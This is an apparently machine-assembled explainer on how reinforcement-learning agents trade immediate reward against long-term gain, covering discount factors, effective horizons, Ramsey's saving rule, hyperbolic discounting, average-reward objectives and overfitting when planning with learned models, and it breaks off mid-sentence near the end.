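# Immediate gain versus long-term growth in learning systems, and how reward design sets the balance

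## What does a learning agent give up when it takes reward now?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, engineers train a system by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total of numerical reward over time. Some actions earn reward immediately. Others give up reward now for reward later, often because they put the system in a better position to earn it. How the system balances the two depends on how its designers add up reward over time, what they reward, and what the system actually learns. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) counts the balance between short-term and long-term objectives among the questions that have stayed central while the field's methods changed.

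The *agent* is the system that acts. At each step it observes the *state* of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a *reward*, a single number. The action also changes the state, which affects what the agent can earn next. The agent's *policy* is its rule for picking an action in each state, and it learns by changing that rule to earn more reward. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard formal version, the Markov decision process. It has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor, explained below. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything in the past that bears on the future.

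A learning agent could run a shop. Its state would be its stock, its cash, the orders on their way and the day of the week. It could sell, reorder, change prices or open a branch, and its reward would be the day's net takings. Researchers test agents on similar work. In Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), a language model runs a simulated vending machine and handles its orders, stock and prices. Each task is very simple, but performance often got worse over long runs. In *AutoVend* (2026), a single agent runs 20 machines at sites from factories to campuses, all sharing one warehouse, and deliveries take time. The agent pays for each restocking visit on the day it happens, but earns the money back only as customers buy.

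### The return and the discount factor

Training aims at the *return*, the sum of present and future rewards. Some tasks have a natural end, as a game does. Researchers call such a bounded stretch an *episode*, and can simply add up the rewards inside it. A shop with no closing date is harder, because the plain sum grows without limit for a good policy and for a mediocre one, and so fails to rank them. The usual remedy is to weight each reward by how late it comes:

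$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward $t$ steps from now, and the *discount factor* γ is a number from 0 to 1. Each additional step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ.

Suppose a customer will pay the shop 100 coins in 50 days. With γ = 0, the payment counts for nothing today. With γ = 0.9, it counts for 100 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a coin, so the agent would prefer one coin now. With γ = 0.99, it counts for about 60 coins.

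The common shorthand for this is the *effective horizon*, 1/(1−γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead still matter (it is also what an income of one coin a step, for ever, adds up to). It is a rule of thumb and no cut-off: at γ = 0.99, some 37% of the total weight lies beyond step 100. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) has an exact version. Choose the share ε of the total weight that you are willing to ignore; the horizon is then the number of steps that holds the rest, which for this kind of discounting is log ε / log γ, rounded up. With ε at 5% the figures are these:

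| γ | Effective horizon, 1/(1−γ) | Steps that hold 95% of the weight | Worth today of 100 coins in 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 29 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 299 | 60.5 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 2,995 | 95.1 |

How far ahead a discount factor makes an agent look depends on the length of a step. With γ = 0.99, the shopkeeping agent has a horizon of 100 steps, which is 100 days if it decides once a day but ten days if it decides once an hour in a shop that opens for ten hours a day. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* points out that for every effective horizon, some task needs a longer one, so no γ below 1 is high enough for every task.

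### What forgone reward can buy

The return splits into today's reward and γ times the return from tomorrow on. That split gives a fairly exact answer to the question of what an agent gives up. Call the *value* of a state the return that the agent can expect from there. If taking the larger reward now leads to state A, and taking the smaller one leads to state B, then the larger reward costs

$$\gamma \,[V(B) - V(A)]$$

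Suppose a wholesaler offers a shop 40 coins today for all its stock. Regular customers would pay only 25, but selling to them would leave the shop in a state worth 30 coins more, valued as of tomorrow. With γ = 0.9, an agent that takes the wholesaler's extra 15 coins gives up 0.9 × 30 = 27 coins of discounted future value. With γ = 0, it counts no loss, however much the better state is worth. Lowering γ usually shrinks a late payoff twice, because the state values are themselves discounted sums. The agent is indifferent between consuming and investing when the immediate gain equals the discounted loss.

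State B can be better because the agent's position in the world is better. The agent reaches that position through *investment*, such as keeping cash in the business, holding more inventory or opening a branch. Even an agent that has learned nothing along the way can earn more from there.

An agent can also give up reward to gain information, which is called *exploration*. The shop knows that a lamp sells well at 10 coins, but tries charging 12 for a week. It may well earn less that week, and may end it with no more stock or money than before, but the agent will have a better estimate of what customers will pay. *Exploitation* would mean keeping the price at 10 because the agent knows it works.

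An agent that takes reward now also gives up understanding. The price test shows only that 12 coins did worse than 10 in this shop that week. If the agent instead spends time and money studying demand and finds that sales follow the school calendar, it can predict sales in months it has not yet traded in, and perhaps at sites it has never tried. François-Lavet and colleagues distinguish "model-free" agents, which learn directly how good each action is or which action to take, from "model-based" agents, which estimate how the environment responds to actions and plan with that estimate. The estimate is a *world model*, and *comprehension* here means having one that captures why actions succeed. An agent can be competent without comprehension, so it does not always earn back the money it spends on this understanding.

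The formula above works for valuing investment, but not the other two. In a Markov decision process that the agent already knows completely, an experiment is worth nothing because there is nothing left to learn. To calculate the value of the week at 12 coins, we have to treat the agent's knowledge as part of the state. It also matters whether the agent can choose its experience. François-Lavet and colleagues distinguish online learning, in which the agent influences what data it gathers, from offline learning, in which it works from a fixed batch. An agent that learns only from another shop's old ledgers can't give up sales to gain information.

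### Myopic and overcautious

The Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, defines myopia as short-sightedness in planning and decision-making, which in the extreme case means considering only immediate reward. In terms of the return, an agent is *myopic* when it gives later consequences little or no weight, and fully myopic when γ = 0. Myopia is an error only when the designer's true aim gives later consequences more weight than the agent does. An agent is *overcautious* when it forgoes gains that the designer's true aim would justify taking, for instance by piling up cash it never spends or turning down a branch that is a good bet.

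Whether a choice is myopic or overcautious therefore depends on the aim. An agent that sells everything to the wholesaler and orders nothing new is right to do so if the shop's owner retires on Friday. If the owner plans to hand the shop on to her daughter in ten years, the same sale is myopic. A large cash reserve may be prudent for the owner with the ten-year plan but overcautious for the one who retires on Friday.

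The two errors are distinct, not opposite ends of a single scale set by γ. An agent may refuse to open a branch because it gives next year's profit no weight, or because it gives that profit plenty of weight but overrates the chance of a loss. An observer who sees only the refusal can't tell which error caused it.

Even without uncertainty, an agent's choices may not reveal how far ahead it looks. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives the example of a fork where the left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately, while the right branch gives rewards of 0, 50 and then −50. With discount factor γ, the return on the right is 50γ − 50γ². The agent goes right when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72 and left when γ is outside that range, so going left is consistent with either a short or a long horizon.

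The fork also shows that the correct choice depends on the designer's aim. Left is correct if the designer wants the largest plain total (10 against 0), though the agent with γ = 0.1 chooses it only by luck. If the designer does not care about anything after the second step, right is correct (50 against 10), and the far-sighted agent is wrong to go left. In a companion example, with an immediate reward of 10 on the left and a large, distant reward on the right, the agent's choice changes only once, at a γ slightly below 0.5.

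Training with a short horizon can help an agent collect more reward over the long run. Samiei and colleagues had agents collect 40 rewards scattered over a grid and scored them on the undiscounted total. After training, the best discount factor was 0.938 (a horizon of about 16 steps) when the rewards lay in tight clusters and 0.969 (about 32 steps) when they were spread out. The longer horizons tested did worse, including γ = 1, even though the score was undiscounted. The environments were small and the learners simple, but the results are enough to show that one cannot tell from the value of γ alone whether it is a mistake.

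### Where a time preference can sit

"The agent's horizon" is thus ambiguous. It can refer to the time preference in the designer's aim, in the training objective, or in the trained system's behaviour, and these three may differ.

*Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors* (Tang, Rowland and colleagues, 2021) observes that in most applications people want to maximise total undiscounted reward but train the agent with a discount. In many simulated robot-control tasks, the discount factor γ is usually 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of 100 steps, while the evaluation runs for 1,000. A reward at the end therefore has a weight of about 1/23,000 in the discounted return from the start, but 1 in the evaluation. The paper reports that the obvious fix, raising γ to 0.999, rarely works well in practice, perhaps because the estimates become too noisy. Common software packages also depart from the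 discounted objective by omitting the factor of γ^t that the theory applies to each update. A decision late in the episode then shapes the policy as strongly as an early one, though the consequences of each decision are still discounted.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) distinguish two discount factors in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. The *evaluation* discount factor is part of the problem and defines success. The *guidance* discount factor is a setting that the engineer gives the planning algorithm. It may reasonably be lower, as long as the resulting policy performs well under the evaluation factor.

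An agent that pursues immediate reward can give up what its designers wanted, as well as later reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a suite of test environments, each with a reward that the agent observes and a performance function that it never does. Where the two differ, researchers can measure how far the agent's behaviour falls short of what the designers wanted. This works because the designers of a toy world can write down their true aim, which the owner of a real shop would probably struggle to do.

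For language models, the horizon often depends far more on the length of the episode than on γ. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) explains that training on human preferences treats one prompt and one response as the whole episode, so the objective includes nothing that happens after the reply. Training for tasks of many steps sums rewards over the whole run. Where a program can check the outcome, reward typically arrives only at the end and γ is set to 1, according to *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026). Late rewards then count as much as early ones, but only within the episode. If an episode is 30 days of running a shop, takings on day 31 count for nothing, so stock left at the end is worthless unless the reward function credits it.

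Researchers measure a trained system's time preference by having it choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later, a method borrowed from behavioural economics. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) models each option's value as the reward multiplied by a weight that depends on the delay. This weight is a more general form of the discount factor, here inferred from choices. *EconEvals* (2025) has models choose, on a user's behalf, between $100 now and another sum one month to five years later, and fits the annual interest rate that best explains the answers. It also uses separate prompts that give the model an interest rate to follow, which helps distinguish an odd preference from an inability to do the arithmetic.

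A model may not have a single discount rate. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models' choices did not follow the regular pattern that discounting predicts. Any pattern that does exist may come from something other than the reward. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) quotes one model's reply when asked how it had reached its answer, which was that it had no preference of its own and had estimated a discount rate typical of people. A model's account of itself is weak evidence, but a model could plausibly acquire a time preference by imitating human impatience, even if the designer did not intend it and the reward function does not include it.

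DeepMind researchers divided goals in general in a similar way, into what Analytics India Magazine summarised as the "wishes", the "blueprint" and the "behaviour". Designers control the balance between immediate and long-term reward to the extent that their aim, the training objective and the trained system's behaviour give the future the same weight, or differ only in ways that still lead to the actions the aim calls for. Changing γ or lengthening the episode affects only the training objective. If the owner wants a shop that lasts ten years and the agent trained on 30-day episodes, choosing a better γ will not show her what the agent does on day 31.

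## When does an agent stop investing and start consuming?

The choice between present and future takings is easiest to study in a shop where everything except capital has been stripped away. At each step the agent takes some capital out and consumes it, and the amount it consumes is its reward. Whatever it leaves in the business grows by a factor G before the next step:

$$k_{t+1} = G\,(k_t - c_t), \qquad r_t = c_t$$

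Here $k_t$ is the capital at step t and $c_t$ is the amount consumed. Growth is certain and the agent knows G, so it has nothing to explore and only has to decide when to consume.

A coin consumed now brings a reward of 1. The same coin left invested for n steps becomes $G^n$ coins, with a discounted value of $(\gamma G)^n$. If γG is below 1, that value shrinks with every step, so the agent should consume everything at once. If γG is above 1, the value grows with every step, so the agent should leave everything invested. If γG is exactly 1, the agent is indifferent between the two.

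With growth of 5% a step, the threshold is γ = 1/1.05, or about 0.952. Suppose two agents, one with γ = 0.95 and one with γ = 0.96, each have 100 coins and can spend them now or wait 50 steps and have 1,147. The first agent values the later sum at 88 coins today, so it spends its 100 now. The second values it at 149, so it waits. Although their effective horizons are close, at 20 and 25 steps, the first agent spends everything immediately and the second never spends.

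Each agent either invests all its capital or consumes all of it, except when γ is exactly at the threshold, where any split is equally good. Because reward is linear in consumption, the choice between consuming and investing is the same for every coin. A designer who tunes γ in an environment like this will see no change in behavior until γ crosses the threshold, and then a complete reversal. A change in the environment can also cause this reversal. If growth falls from 5% to 4%, the agent with γ = 0.96 switches from waiting to consuming everything.

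### With a deadline and without one

If the episode ends after step 50, the patient agent consumes nothing until step 50, then consumes everything at that step. This maximizes the return as defined, but it would not suit an owner who wanted income before then.

Without a deadline, the patient agent postpones consumption forever and earns zero, because consuming one step later is always worth 0.8% more. Each comparison it makes is correct, but the problem has no best plan because discounting, which usually keeps the return finite, doesn't do so here. An agent that consumed 0.5% of its capital each step would still see its consumption grow by about 4.5% a step, faster than γ = 0.96 shrinks the weights, so its return would be infinite. An agent that consumed 0.1% would also have an infinite return, so the formula can't rank the two.

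An agent can postpone its reward forever even without explosive growth. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* describes an agent that receives a single reward when it chooses to collect. The reward at step k is (k−1)/k, so it is 1/2 at step 2, 2/3 at step 3, and always less than 1. Without discounting, an agent with a lifetime of m steps should wait until step m to collect, and one with an unlimited lifetime never collects, which the paper sums up as "Immortal agents are lazy". Discounting does solve the problem here, because waiting adds less and less to the reward while discounting reduces its value by the same fraction at each step. Maximizing the discounted reward shows that the agent collects at about the square root of its effective horizon, which for γ = 0.999 means step 32.

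Returns to capital usually dwindle too. A second branch earns less than the first once the best site has gone. Suppose that k coins left in the business become f(k) coins by the next step, where f flattens as k grows. One more coin left in costs a reward of 1 now and brings f′(k) coins at the next step, worth γf′(k) today. The agent therefore keeps investing until

$$f'(k) = \frac{1}{\gamma}$$

If f(k) = k + 10√k, the profit per step is 10√k. With γ = 0.95, the agent builds its capital up to 9,025 coins and then consumes the whole profit of 950 coins each step. With γ = 0.96, it stops at 14,400 coins and consumes 1,200 each step. A lower γ still means a smaller business, but the size now changes gradually with γ instead of jumping at a threshold. The switch from investing to consuming is still abrupt, because with linear reward the agent consumes nothing until it reaches its target capital.

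### When the reward flattens

Like growth, reward can have diminishing returns. If growth is again constant at G and the reward is the logarithm of consumption, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of reward. An extra coin is then worth 1/c to an agent already consuming c.

Suppose the agent moves one coin of consumption from this step to the next. It loses 1/c now and gains G coins later, each worth γ/c′, where c′ is the next step's consumption. At the best plan the loss and the gain are equal, so c′ = γG·c. The only plan that satisfies this for ever, without wasting capital or running out of it, is to consume a fixed share of capital at every step:

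$$c_t = (1-\gamma)\,k_t$$

The share does not depend on the growth factor. Faster growth raises the return on saving, but it also makes the agent richer later, so an extra coin is worth less to it then. With a logarithmic reward, the two effects cancel exactly.

Starting from 100 coins, the agent with γ = 0.95 now consumes 5 coins in the first step, and its capital shrinks by 0.25% a step. The agent with γ = 0.96 consumes 4, and its capital grows by 0.8% a step. After 50 steps they have 88 and 149 coins. These are the same figures as before, but they now measure actual capital instead of the value of a distant windfall. The more patient agent's consumption overtakes the other's at step 22.

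A more general reward function makes an extra coin worth $c^{-\eta}$ to an agent consuming c, where η measures how quickly reward flattens. Linear reward has η = 0 and logarithmic reward has η = 1. The same one-coin argument gives

$$\frac{c_{t+1}}{c_t} = (\gamma G)^{1/\eta}$$

When r and ρ are small, this means that consumption grows at about (r − ρ)/η per step, where r = G − 1 is the growth rate and ρ = 1/γ − 1 is the *discount rate*, which is how economists express γ. Economists call this the Ramsey rule. The table uses it with G = 1.05.

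| η | Share of capital consumed per step, γ = 0.95 | Share consumed, γ = 0.96 | Change in consumption per step, γ = 0.95 and 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | all | none | no steady path |
| 0.5 | 5.2% | 3.2% | −0.5%, +1.6% |
| 1 (logarithm) | 5.0% | 4.0% | −0.25%, +0.8% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 4.4% | −0.12%, +0.4% |

The more sharply reward flattens, the less a given change in γ alters what the agent does today. Enough flattening also prevents endless postponement. With G = 1.05 and γ = 0.96, a best plan exists for any η above about 0.16.

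Over a long enough run, an agent still runs its capital down to almost nothing if γG is below 1 and grows it without limit if γG is above 1. Curvature in the reward only slows this divergence. Where returns to capital diminish, f′(k) replaces G in the rule, and consumption stops growing where f′(k) = 1/γ. This is the same stopping point as in the linear case, so η affects how gradually the agent reaches it but not where it is.

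A designer could therefore reward the agent for the logarithm of its takings, so that its behaviour responds smoothly to γ. This has no downside only if the owner also values money that way. Suppose she instead wants the largest discounted number of coins by step 50, with γ = 0.96. Waiting until the end to consume is worth 149 coins to her. An agent rewarded for the logarithm starts by consuming 4.6% of its capital and raises the share as the deadline approaches, to 12% with ten steps left and 100% at the last. By her measure that plan is worth about 115 coins, nearly a quarter less, so the agent is short-sighted by her standard even though its γ hasn't changed.

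### Ramsey's saving problem

The rule goes back to the British mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey, who asked in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928) how much of its income a nation should save. He refused to discount future enjoyment, calling the practice "ethically indefensible" and attributing it to weakness of imagination. Without discounting, the sum of enjoyment over an infinite future was infinite. He therefore assumed that enjoyment has a ceiling, which he named Bliss, and looked for the plan with the smallest total shortfall from it over all time. That total is finite if the nation approaches Bliss fast enough.

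John Maynard Keynes supplied Ramsey with a short argument for the answer. Suppose the nation saves z pounds a year and this year saves one pound less. It gains the marginal utility of a pound, u. In exchange, it reaches every later stage 1/z of a year late, so it spends 1/z of a year more at its present level of enjoyment U and 1/z of a year less at Bliss, B. The gain and the loss balance when

$$z \cdot u = B - U$$

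Ramsey applied this rule to a family with an income of £500 a year, using made-up utilities in which Bliss is 8 and spending £200 gives 3. At that level of spending, an extra pound adds about 1/60 of a unit of utility. Multiplying this by the £300 saved gives 5, which equals the shortfall from Bliss (8 − 3). The family should therefore save 60% of its income, which Ramsey admitted was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

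Ramsey's patient nation eventually enjoys its wealth, while the immortal agent that could collect only once never acts. This is because the agent loses nothing by putting off its single payment, whereas every year the nation lives below Bliss adds to a total it is trying to minimize.

When Ramsey allowed discounting, he found that the marginal utility of consumption falls at the rate r − ρ, where r is the interest rate and ρ is the discount rate. This is the rule above in continuous time. If marginal utility is proportional to $c^{-\eta}$, where c is consumption, the share of investment income to save is (r − ρ)/(ηr). With η = 2 and no discounting, that share is half at any positive interest rate. With interest at 5%, discounting at 3% reduces it to a fifth. If the discount rate is above the interest rate, the community runs down its capital, borrows what it can, and its consumption falls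 towards bare subsistence.

Ramsey also considered an economy in which families have different discount rates. Families whose discount rate is below the interest rate end up at Bliss, and the rest end up at subsistence. An individual with a finite but long enough life saves at first and later spends down his capital, which Ramsey called "splashing". Attanasio writes in *Frank Ramsey's A Mathematical Theory of Saving* that Ramsey's article contained the seeds of both the modern theory of optimal growth and the life-cycle theory of personal saving.

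### The threshold in a simulated agent

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, built a small environment to isolate the effect of discounting. At every step, the agent can take a reward of 4 or follow a path that gives nothing until the sixth step, when it gives 1,000. Taking the 4 partway along the path sends the agent back to the start. The agent already knows how the environment works, so it has nothing to learn. It chooses its actions by sampling possible futures up to ten steps ahead.

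The agent ran for 200 steps at each γ from 0.1 to 1.0, in increments of 0.1. With γ at 0.4 or below, it took the reward of 4 every time and collected 792 in total. With γ at 0.6 or above, it always took the long path and collected 33,000, about 42 times as much. At 0.5 it switched erratically between the two. There were therefore two stable behaviours across the whole range of γ, as expected when reward is linear.

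An exact planner would have waited even at a discount factor of 0.5, where a reward of 1,000 six steps away is worth about 16 today and taking 4 at every step forever is worth 8. This supports Lamont and colleagues, who suspected that the sampling was too inaccurate to separate the two options.

### Plans that an agent will not keep

All the agents so far multiply a reward's weight by the same γ for each step of delay. Psychologists and economists have long held that people do something else, and often describe it with *hyperbolic* discounting, in which a reward delayed by d steps has a weight of

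$$\frac{1}{1+\kappa d}$$

A larger κ means more impatience. The weight falls steeply at first and then more slowly, so delaying an immediate reward by a day lowers its weight a lot, while an extra day hardly matters for a reward already a month away.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, cite the standard example. Many people would choose $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30 days, but when the 30 days are up they would take $100 at once over $110 tomorrow. With κ = 0.2 per day, the numbers come out like this:

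| | $100 on the earlier day | $110 a day later | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen 30 days ahead | 100/7 = 14.3 | 110/7.2 = 15.3 | wait for $110 |
| Seen on the day | 100 | 110/1.2 = 91.7 | take $100 |

Any κ above 0.1 gives the same reversal. A constant γ can't produce it, because the comparison is always between 100 and 110γ, however far away the two dates are.

The investing agent runs into the same problem. If it has 110 coins to spend over three days, with logarithmic reward, no growth and κ = 1, the three days have weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. With logarithmic reward, the best plan splits the money in proportion to these weights, so the agent plans to spend 60, 30 and 20 coins. On the second day it has 50 coins left, but that day now has a weight of 1 and the third a weight of 1/2, so it spends 33 coins instead of 30 and leaves 17. The agent has had no new information or setback, and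 it overspends only because a day has passed.

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved that if the weight on a reward depends only on its delay, only a constant discount rate ensures that an agent keeps to its plan. The relative weight of any two future dates must stay the same as they come closer, so each extra step of delay must multiply the weight by the same factor, as γ does. Ramsey had already noted in 1928 that if people discounted the next fifty years more steeply than later ones, the people alive in 2000 would disagree with their ancestors about how to weigh 2000 against 2050. *Being serious about non-commitment* shows that in Ramsey's own growth model, once the discount rate varies, later decision-makers will not carry out the original plan unless someone can bind them to it.

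Lattimore and Hutter extended Strotz's result to agents whose discounting changes with age. Such an agent keeps to its plans only if its weights at any later age are the original weights for the remaining dates, multiplied by some constant. A fixed closing date meets this condition. A rolling window, in which the agent always cares about only the next H steps, does not. Suppose an agent with a two-step window faces the problem where the single reward rises from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. At each step it plans to collect the slightly larger reward at the next step, but when it gets there it makes the same plan again, so it never earns anything. Game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead use this kind of window. Lattimore and Hutter say that serious trouble seems rare there, presumably because few games pay off in this way.

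Lamont and colleagues reproduced this kind of procrastination with hyperbolic discounting. At κ = 1.8, the agent planned at every one of the 200 steps to take the reward of 4 now and set off for the reward of 1,000 at the next step. It never set off, and finished with a total of 792. They also tried *power* discounting, where the weight falls with the agent's age t as $t^{-1.01}$. That agent's horizon lengthens as it gets older. It took the small reward for about 100 steps, then mixed the two, and finally took the long path every time, for a total of 15,412. It always followed its plan, because these weights are tied to fixed dates and so pass Lattimore and Hutter's test.

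These two runs are more useful as illustrations of the theory than as tests of it. In the paper, hyperbolic agents become more patient as κ rises, although its formula implies they should become less patient. Under the power formula, a reward of 1,000 at the seventh step is worth about 140 at the first, so an exact planner would have taken the long path from the start. The sampling or the code probably contributed to both results.

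Strotz describes two strategies for an agent that foresees its own change of mind. In *precommitment*, the agent removes the later choice, often at some loss, as people do when they join a savings scheme with poor returns. In *consistent planning*, the agent picks the best plan among those it will actually follow. Strotz thought people do not precommit more often because uncertainty makes it valuable to keep options open. Inconsistency can also produce a miser instead of a spendthrift. In a footnote, Strotz considers someone whose weights rise with delay, and who therefore saves for a purchase that he keeps putting off.

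*LLM economicus?* (2024) fitted the hyperbolic discounting formula to language models' choices over delays from one month to 50 years, and found that every model tested discounted more steeply than people do. Those models are now old, and a fitted curve doesn't show that a model would change its choice as a payment came closer. Testing that would require giving the model the same choice at two different distances from the payment.

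### Discounting as the risk of not being there to collect

Ramsey thought his most serious omission was the chance that a war or an earthquake would destroy the savings. Discounting can represent this kind of risk. Suppose the shop has a 5% chance at every step of closing for good with all its capital inside. A coin left in for n steps becomes $1.05^n$ coins with probability $0.95^n$, so its expected value is $0.9975^n$. Even an agent with no impatience should then consume everything immediately, as the agent with γ = 0.95 did.

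*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) shows that, under any policy, each action has the same value for an agent with discount factor γ and no risk of dying as for an agent that does not discount but has a probability 1 − γ of dying at each step. Dying here means only that rewards stop. γ can therefore be read as an estimate of the agent's chance of surviving the next step, and a designer could in principle get it from data.

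A designer can count the same risk twice. If a simulated shop already goes bankrupt in 1% of steps and the designer also sets γ = 0.99 to allow for bankruptcy, the agent behaves as if the risk were about 2%. Lattimore and Hutter note that an environment can represent such risks without a discount function, although a discount function gives the designer a direct way to adjust how myopic the agent is.

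Often nobody knows the risk. Suppose the shop is equally likely to be in a safe street, where it has a 1% chance of closing each day, or in a bad one, where the chance is 20%. Its chance of surviving the first day is 89.5%, so an agent offered 100 coins today or 110 tomorrow should take the 100, because 110 × 0.895 is about 98. If the shop is still open on day 30, it is almost certainly in the safe street, and its chance of surviving one more day is about 99%. An agent choosing between 100 coins on day 30 and 110 on day 31 should therefore plan to wait, because 110 × 0.99 is about 109. This is the same pattern of choices as in the dollar example, and it comes from ordinary reasoning about risk.

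Fedus and colleagues, building on work by the biologist Peter Sozou, show that if the rate of risk is unknown and follows an exponential distribution with mean k, the chance of surviving t steps is 1/(1 + kt), which is the hyperbolic formula. They tested the idea in a toy environment where the agent chooses one of several paths. Path i is i² steps long and gives a reward of i at the end, and each episode has its own hidden risk per step. An agent that discounted hyperbolically with the right k estimated the value of the paths with a mean squared error of 0.002. With the best single discount factor, the error was 0.566, although the agent still picked the right path.

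Much of that advantage depended on knowing the risk. When k was half the true value, the error rose to 0.814, worse than the best single γ. When the risks followed a uniform distribution, the two methods had similar errors, 0.235 and 0.266. The team also built a hyperbolic agent for Atari video games, and it beat a strong standard agent on 14 of 19 games. But a version that also learned over many horizons and then acted on ordinary discounting did about as well, so the gain did not come from the hyperbolic choices.

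An agent can be uncertain about risk and still keep to its plans. If the shop is open on day 30, the agent has learned that its street is probably safe, and it still prefers to wait for the 110 coins, as planned. Its weights are survival probabilities attached to fixed dates. Surviving multiplies all the remaining weights by the same constant, so they meet Lattimore and Hutter's condition. The reversal returns if the agent applies 1/(1 + kt) afresh each morning, ignoring the days it has already survived.

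## Does a longer horizon always earn more in the long run?

Suppose the shop's owner wants the shop to earn as much as possible over many years, no matter when the money arrives. An agent that knows exactly how the shop works should look as far ahead as she does. But an agent that has to learn from limited data often earns more over those years if it is trained with a shorter horizon.

### Doing without the discount

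The owner could drop the discount factor and ask for the highest *average reward*, which is what a policy earns per step over the long run:

$$\bar r = \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t$$

Unlike the plain sum, this usually stays finite in a task that never ends, so it can rank policies without any γ.

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, give an example with a single choice. Going left earns a reward of 1 immediately, and going right earns a reward of 2 on the fifth step. If both routes take five steps to return to the start, going left averages 0.2 a step and going right averages 0.4. A discounting agent compares 1 with 2γ⁴, so it goes right only if γ is above about 0.84.

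Any γ above 0.84 produces the policy with the higher average reward. A policy that is optimal for every γ close enough to 1 is called *Blackwell optimal*, after David Blackwell, who showed in 1962 that every decision process with finitely many states and actions has one. Such a policy also earns the highest average reward, so each finite task has its own threshold for γ, above which the optimal policy has the highest average. A shop whose capital can grow without limit has infinitely many states, so Blackwell's result does not apply to the agent that postpones consumption for ever.

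A one-time gain or loss doesn't change the long-run average reward. An agent that wastes 1,000 coins on its first day and then runs the shop perfectly has the same average as one that wastes nothing. Blackwell optimality is stricter, because losing the 1,000 coins lowers the discounted total at any γ below 1.

If γ is below the threshold, the loss can be unlimited. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) describes a row of six positions with a goal at one end. The five steps to the goal cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, or 15 in total, while staying away costs 1 per step forever. With γ = 0.9, the discounted cost is 10 for staying away and about 11.4 for the trip, so the optimal policy never reaches the goal. It does so only if γ is above about 0.92.

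Naik and colleagues' more basic objection to discounting concerns *function approximation*. Most real problems have too many states for a table with an entry for each, so engineers use a neural network or some other compact formula, which can't represent every policy. A policy is usually defined as optimal if its discounted value is at least as high as any other policy's in every state. Such a policy always exists when a table is used, but there may be none among the policies a compact formula can represent.

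Suppose quiet and busy days alternate in the shop, and the agent can't tell them apart, so it must charge the same price on both. With γ = 0.9, the two possible prices compare like this:

| | Takings, quiet day | Takings, busy day | Value from a quiet day | Value from a busy day | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low price | 50 | 60 | 547 | 553 | 55 |
| High price | 30 | 79 | 532 | 558 | 54.5 |

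The low price is better starting from a quiet day and the high price starting from a busy one, so neither is optimal by the usual definition. The low price has the higher average reward. An agent that could tell the days apart would do best from either start by charging the low price on quiet days and the high price on busy ones.

One could combine the state values into a single score by weighting each value by how often the agent visits that state. For the low price, the mean of 547 and 553 is 550, and multiplying by 1 − γ gives 55, the average reward. Naik and colleagues point out that this happens for every γ, so the objective doesn't depend on the discount. Common algorithms choose the action with the highest discounted value in the current state instead of maximising this score, so γ still determines whether the agent goes left or right.

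One could also score each policy by its discounted value from the starting state. Naik and colleagues reject this for continuing tasks because a long-lived agent may never see its starting state again. Their objection seems right for a shop that stays open indefinitely, but less so for a system that starts afresh with each question. For such a system, the value from the start is a well-defined objective, even with a neural network.

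Naik and colleagues argue that raising γ towards 1 is not a practical solution either. Most algorithms that learn discounted values become less stable as γ rises, and nobody knows in advance how high γ needs to be, because that depends on how long actions take to have consequences. The researchers recommend algorithms that maximise average reward directly. They accept that discounting might still be useful as part of a learning algorithm, with γ as a setting to tune and not part of the definition of success.

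### Planning with a model that is partly wrong

An agent that plans with a learned world model feeds each prediction into the next, so its errors compound. If each predicted step has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a 10-step plan has a 60% chance of having no errors, and a 50-step plan has an 8% chance.

Jiang and colleagues tested what this does to the best planning horizon. They generated 1,000 random decision processes, each with ten states and two actions. For each process they drew data sets of 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of ten random actions each. They estimated a model from each data set and computed the best policy for that model under guidance discount factors from 0 to 0.99. Then they scored every policy in the true environment, using an evaluation discount factor of 0.99.

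As γ rose, the loss fell and then rose. The best γ increased with the amount of data, but its average stayed below about 0.65 even with 50 runs. The team computed each policy exactly, so a shorter horizon helped because the model was wrong, not because it saved computation.

Jiang and colleagues explain this as *overfitting*, or fitting chance patterns in the data that will not recur. With known rewards and no ties, only the policy that takes the largest immediate reward in every state can be optimal at γ = 0. As γ rises, more policies can be optimal under some possible model of the environment, and those that could be optimal at a lower γ still can be. With ten states and two actions, there are 1,024 policies, and at least 256 of them can be optimal when γ is close enough to 1. The more policies that can be optimal, the more easily a chance pattern in the data makes a bad one look best.

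They also prove an upper limit on the loss. With probability at least 1 − δ,

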